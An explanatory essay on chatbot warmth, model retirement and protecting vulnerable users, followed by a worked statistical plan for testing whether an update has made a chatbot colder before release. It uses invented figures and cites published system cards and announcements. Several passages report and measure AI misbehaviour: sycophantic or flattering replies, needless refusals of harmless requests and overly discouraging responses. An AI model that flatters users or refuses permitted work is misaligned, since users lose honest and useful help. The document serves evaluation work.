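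Preserving a model's weights keeps the option of bringing it back, but users can't talk to it in the meantime. Anthropic writes that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Its *Model deprecations* repeats the hope of making past models public again but sets no date. Settings can resolve disputes over tone only up to a point. Adding a warmth control to the current model is cheap, but some users want a particular old model, and even a combination of controls might not reproduce it.

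### Who decides which is which?

People who favour user choice argue that adults can decide how they want a chatbot to talk and whether to keep using a familiar one. They can point out that a company may call any unpopular change a safety measure, and that people who used GPT-4o for creative work lost it along with those who had become dependent on it. OpenAI's Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism, and the same objection applies to a company that decides this for its users.

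Those who put protection first reply that the people at greatest risk may be the least able to choose well. Someone who has withdrawn from their friends might set warmth to "More" and insist on keeping the version that encourages the withdrawal. Axios also warned that tailoring a chatbot's tone and memory to individuals could create false intimacy or reinforce their existing views. But the automatic model switching that OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced for sensitive conversations overrides the user's choice when a change of voice may hurt most.

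Both positions assume that the company can identify who needs protection, which is probably difficult. By OpenAI's estimate, 1,500 of every million weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. Suppose a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 attached users and about 5,000 others, so about four in five flagged people would not have the problem. If flagged users get a cooler chatbot, most of those affected will be people who merely liked a warm one. OpenAI acknowledges that a system that finds most of the rare cases will also produce false alarms.

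The problem is made worse by doubts about motive, because a company has commercial reasons to say that making a chatbot warmer or retiring an old model is for the user's benefit. Warmth may keep people subscribed, and retiring a model saves money. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that the October 2025 safeguards followed an earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. It also mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that treated real people as competition for ChatGPT. This history is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that the safeguards were insincere.

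Chatbots can sometimes protect users at risk without changing their tone for everyone. When OpenAI added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, users in its internal tests showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. That average could still hide a group who found the replies colder. The people to ask are those who talk to ChatGPT about their feelings but show no signs of crisis or dependence, because they are the most likely to lose a tone they like because of a safeguard meant for someone else.

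## How would a developer test for a loss of warmth before release?

Suppose a developer has a new version of a chatbot that is better at mathematics and coding, and wants to know before launch whether it has also become colder. The update and its scores, standard deviations and limits are invented to show the arithmetic.

### Choosing the conversations

The prompts should come from real conversations, with users' permission and without identifying details. A random sample would contain few emotional messages, so the developer takes 200 prompts from each of four groups:

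- ordinary requests, such as recipes and spreadsheets
- messages from people who want comfort or company
- practical requests that mention bad news, such as the funeral bill
- long conversations that have already run for 30 turns or more

An average over all topics can hide a problem in one of them. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The company created training examples from the situations where this happened, and Claude Opus 4.7's rate in relationship conversations was half that of Opus 4.6. A developer who trains on known failures needs new conversations for the next test, because the old ones resemble the training data.

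In the long conversations, both versions read the same saved history and write only the next reply. This keeps the comparison fair, but the history contains the old version's replies, and the new version may copy their tone. The developer therefore also runs some conversations from the first message, with a simulated user that responds to each version. Every test uses the system prompt that the released chatbot will use.

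### Running the old version against itself

A chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so the developer first measures how much warmth scores differ when the version stays the same (the noise floor). The old version answers each prompt ten times, in two batches of five. An LLM judge scores the warmth of every reply from 1 to 10 without being shown which batch it came from. For each prompt, the developer subtracts one batch's average score from the other's.

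Suppose the scores of single replies to the same prompt have a variance of 0.5, which is a standard deviation of about 0.7. The difference between two averages of five then has a variance of 0.5/5 + 0.5/5 = 0.2, or a standard deviation of 0.45. Over 200 prompts, chance alone should keep the average difference within this range 95% of the time:

±1.96 × 0.45 / √200 ≈ ±0.06

If two batches from the old version differ by 0.2, something is probably wrong with the test. For example, one batch may have run with a different system prompt, or the judge may have become stricter between batches.

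A tester can reduce noise by averaging more replies per prompt. This is safer than lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The new version now answers the same prompts, five times each, and the tester subtracts the old average from the new one for every prompt. Suppose the 200 differences in one group have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval around their average is

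±1.96 × 0.8 / √200 ≈ ±0.11

This is wider than the noise floor because an update can affect some prompts more than others. A drop of 0.08 would exceed the noise floor, so it would probably be real for these 200 prompts. But it is smaller than 0.11, so a different 200 prompts of the same kind might show no drop.

Comparing the versions prompt by prompt makes the test much more precise. Some messages invite more warmth than others, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation. If each version's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts, a tester who ignored the pairing would get an interval of about ±0.24.

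The test produces 1,000 pairs of replies per group, but the five replies to one prompt are not independent evidence about how the chatbot treats other prompts. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent would overstate the test's precision by shrinking the interval to about ±0.07.

Related prompts cause the same problem. If the 200 prompts were 50 situations, each worded in four ways, and the differences within a situation had a correlation of 0.5, the interval should be about ±0.18. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarity within each group of related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

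### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A small enough test will usually find no significant difference, even if the chatbot has become colder. With 20 prompts instead of 200, the interval would be about ±0.37, so for a measured fall of 0.3 in average warmth, it would run from −0.67 to 0.07. Because the interval includes zero, the fall is not statistically significant, but the true loss could be twice as large as the measured one.

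In an equivalence test, the developer must show that warmth has not changed by more than a margin chosen beforehand, here 0.3 points. The new version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies between −0.3 and 0.3, which is slightly stricter than using a 90% interval, as many equivalence tests do. With 200 prompts, the measured change must be within about 0.19 points of zero. A version that had truly lost 0.3 points would pass only 2.5% of the time, and an unchanged version would almost always pass.

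A version can therefore pass despite a statistically significant loss. If warmth falls by 0.12, the interval runs from −0.23 to −0.01, so the loss is probably real but smaller than the margin.

Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be, so the developer could show people pairs of replies with different warmth scores and find the smallest gap that they reliably notice. The margin should also limit increases, since a sudden rise in warmth may be a sign of flattery.

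Keeman and Keeman's data only partly support their claim that empathy was "statistically identical" across three models, which they based on the lack of significant differences. The interval calculated earlier for GPT-5-mini's change from GPT-4o, −0.13 to 0.33, excludes a loss of 0.3 but narrowly fails the two-sided test because it doesn't exclude a gain of 0.3. A paired analysis by script could give a different answer, because the 70 conversations per model were repeat runs of 14 scripts.

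*Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, a small public test from June 2026, compared seven models with Claude Opus 4.6. A judge scored replies to 30 prompts on eight traits, including how warm or clinical they were, and only average differences of at least 1 point on a seven-point scale counted as significant. No trait moved by more than 0.6 between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the test cites this result as evidence that minor updates are safe with a good system prompt. But users might notice a change of 0.6, and the published results include neither confidence intervals nor a comparison of Opus 4.6 with itself. None of the six prompt categories involved emotional support.

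### Sycophancy, crises and needless refusals

The developer scores these three separately from warmth, because a combined score lets a gain in one quality cancel a loss in another. For example, Keeman and Keeman's weighted "trust score" did not differ significantly across the three models (9.07 for GPT-4o and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini), even though crisis detection had improved and advice safety had declined.

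To test for sycophancy, the developer uses 1,000 conversations in which the user defends a false belief or a rash plan over several messages, and counts how often each version gives in. The developer also tests for needless refusals with 1,000 harmless requests that have alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a frozen program.

Crisis failures need a larger test because they may be rare but severe. If a version fails once in 1,000 conversations, the probability of seeing no failure in n conversations is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A test of 200 conversations would have only an 18% chance of including a failure.

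Detecting a change in a rare failure is harder still. The developer would need about 23,500 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000. A more practical approach is to write difficult conversations that are likely to cause failures and have clinicians read every suspected failure.

People should also read a sample of the replies that the judge passes. Keeman and Keeman cite a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which superficial features, particularly apologetic language, changed judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A judge could therefore rate a version as safer only because it apologizes more often.

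Finally, people compare the two versions' replies without knowing which is which. A fall in the new version's win rate from 50% to 45.8%, the size of the earlier example, would take about this many votes to detect with 80% probability:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.042² ≈ 1,100

These must be independent votes. If each person votes ten times and their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 2,100.

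### Many measures and a changing judge

With enough measures, some will look worse by chance. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each result must be significant at the 0.25% level.

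That correction also makes real losses harder to detect, so it suits an exploratory search through dozens of traits better than a release decision. For that decision, the developer names a few measures in advance and requires the new version to pass every one. Adding a measure can't make a bad version more likely to pass, though it makes a good version more likely to fail by chance.

The judge can change too, particularly if another company runs it. A developer can check for this by having the current judge rescore the old version's saved replies. Suppose the old version averaged 7.4 for warmth in March and the new version averages 7.1 in June. If the old version's saved replies also average 7.1 when the June judge rescores them, the judge has become stricter, and that explains the whole 0.3 drop.

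To avoid this mistake, the developer scores old and new replies together, in random order, with the same copy of the judge. It also keeps a few hundred replies that people have rated. If a new judge scores those replies differently from the old one, the developer has to reset the margin, since 0.3 points may not mean the same thing on the new judge's scale.

Saved replies also let the developer compare each new version with one from a year or more ago. Without this comparison, the developer could miss a full-point loss spread over five updates, because each 0.2-point loss could pass the equivalence test with enough prompts.

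### Deciding whether to release

Suppose the fictional update produces these results:

| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Invented result, with 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth: ordinary requests | Change within ±0.3 | −0.05 (−0.16 to 0.06) | Pass |
| Warmth: people seeking comfort | Change within ±0.3 | +0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | Pass |
| Warmth: practical requests with bad news | Change within ±0.3 | −0.42 (−0.53 to −0.31) | Fail |
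| Warmth: long conversations | Change within ±0.3 | −0.22 (−0.33 to −0.11) | Unclear |
| Sycophancy | Rise below 2 points | 8% to 7% (−3.3 to +1.3 points) | Pass |
| Needless refusals | Rise below 2 points | 3.2% to 3.0% (−1.7 to +1.3 points) | Pass |
| Severe crisis failures | None in 3,000 | None | Pass |

The average change in warmth across the four groups is −0.17 (interval about −0.22 to −0.11), so a developer who looked only at the average would release this version. The results for each group show that this version still comforts people who ask for comfort but may give the woman with the funeral bill only a number.

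The failed group should block the release, because the loss affects how the chatbot treats people in distress. A severe crisis failure should also block it, as should a rise in sycophancy or refusals that might exceed the limit, especially refusals of urgent health questions. An unclear result isn't a pass. Here the developer could test 600 new long conversations, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.06. It should set that number in advance, because adding prompts until the version passes makes it more likely to pass by chance.

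If the developer then trains the model to be warmer, it has to repeat all the tests, since the repair could increase sycophancy.

The release notes should list deliberate changes of tone and losses that are real but within the margin, but neither should block the release. Where blind raters disagree, such as on emojis or length, the developer can offer a setting, provided that every option passes the sycophancy and crisis tests. The failed group above would still count as a failure even if the developer offered a "warmer" option.

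The developer collects testers' impressions before anyone sees the scores. Experienced testers talk at length with two unlabelled versions and write down whether the second feels different, how, and in which message. Some of them unknowingly get the old version twice. If 2 of 12 testers who got the old version twice object to the second one, and 9 of 12 who got the new version object to it, the difference is evidence of a real change. The first figure is the false-alarm rate, which was missing from OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update.

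Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that the scores miss, and testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After an objection, the probability of a fault is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 28%

That is too low to justify abandoning the update but high enough to delay it for a week. During that week, the developer turns the testers' examples into new prompts and checks whether the difference recurs and whether it is harmful. If nobody can explain the objection but a second blind group repeats it, the release should stay on hold.

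### Releasing in stages

Even this plan will miss some losses of warmth, because a prompt set can't reproduce the memories, habits and months of shared history that people bring. The developer could therefore release the new version to 1% of users for two weeks and then to 10% for six weeks, while a randomly chosen group keeps the old version. The six-week trial described earlier can run during the second stage.

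By contrast, OpenAI began rolling out its flattering update of April 2025 on a Thursday and finished on the Friday.

During each stage, the developer tracks measures that the training did not reward. It surveys randomly selected users instead of relying on those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and has people review suspected failures to respond well to users in crisis. It also gives users of the old and new versions the same button for trying the other one. If 4% of people with the new version press it and 1% of people with the old version do, the 3-point gap suggests a preference for the old version, because curiosity should affect both groups. The developer decides beforehand which results will trigger a return to the old version, and keeps that version running so it can switch back quickly.

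Naito recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement dates, change logs and a short period in which both versions are available. He also suggests monitoring attachment without reading conversations, through broad signals such as sustained daily use or repeated returns to a model after a retirement notice. These proposals are sensible, but they are based on 150 posts about one abrupt switch, so we can't tell from this evidence how much a gentler switch would help. Daily use also doesn't necessarily indicate attachment, because someone may use a chatbot every day only for spreadsheets.

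OpenAI has adopted part of this. Its June 2026 release notes said that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor appeared. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that even subtle changes of tone can cause a backlash. It reported a three-month overlap for GPT-5.3 Instant, but only for paid users, so people on the free plan had no such period in which to compare the two models. When GPT-5.2 left ChatGPT, existing conversations switched automatically to GPT-5.5, so a user could return to an old chat and get replies in a different tone.

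### What developers published in 2026

*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of that model's March launch, set a goal close to the one in this plan. OpenAI wanted a more consistent personality across updates, so that ChatGPT would stay "familiar and stable". The announcement gave examples of the changes in tone, but gave figures for accuracy, including 26.8% fewer hallucinations on high-stakes questions when the model could search the web.

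In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. OpenAI praised the new reply for dropping the old one's opening, "you're not broken, and it's not just you". But the new reply also opens by reassuring the user that the difficulty isn't usually due to something being wrong with people. One pair of replies can't show how often either version opens with reassurance, or whether users mind it.

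In its May announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. It also wrote that the new replies were tighter while "keeping the warmth and personality" of ChatGPT, but it published no measurement of that warmth. The release notes for the style updates of 28 May and 24 June contain no measurements of tone either.

OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates. It did so in the GPT-5.3 announcement, where it acknowledged that replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean could sound stilted, but the 24 June entry lists only improvements.

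Anthropic reports on some qualities related to warmth in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to scoring warmth and flattery separately. Anthropic found that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who tracked only sycophancy would have missed the increase in wet blanket responses.

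Other cards from the same year compare how successive models respond to vulnerable users:

| Claude model | Comparison that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Similar on user wellbeing overall, but some worse responses about suicide and self-harm |
| Opus 5, July | Comparable to Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mixed safety results overall, but about as good as Mythos 5 over several turns |

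Anthropic wrote that changes to the Claude app's system prompt had largely dealt with the problems in the June models. It also found that safety instructions in the app improved Mythos 5.1's responses. Products that other companies build on these models don't automatically get those instructions, so they need their own tests. Anthropic summarised its results for Opus 5 as "comparable", which is most useful with a stated margin, for the same reason that a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't count as a pass.

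These statements omit most of what an outsider would need to judge a change in warmth, including a warmth score with an interval, the noise floor, the size of loss that would stop a release, how often testers objected, and what happened when they did. The companies may run warmth tests privately, and they have a good reason not to publish the prompts, which could end up in training data. They could still publish the method, the limits and the results for each group, and let an outside organisation hold the prompts.

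Outsiders could also run the comparison if they had fixed copies of both versions. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 Instant to programmers as *chat-latest*, and the May style update changed the model there as well as in ChatGPT. Unless OpenAI offers a fixed copy of the earlier version, outsiders have to rely on saved replies, as they do for GPT-4o.
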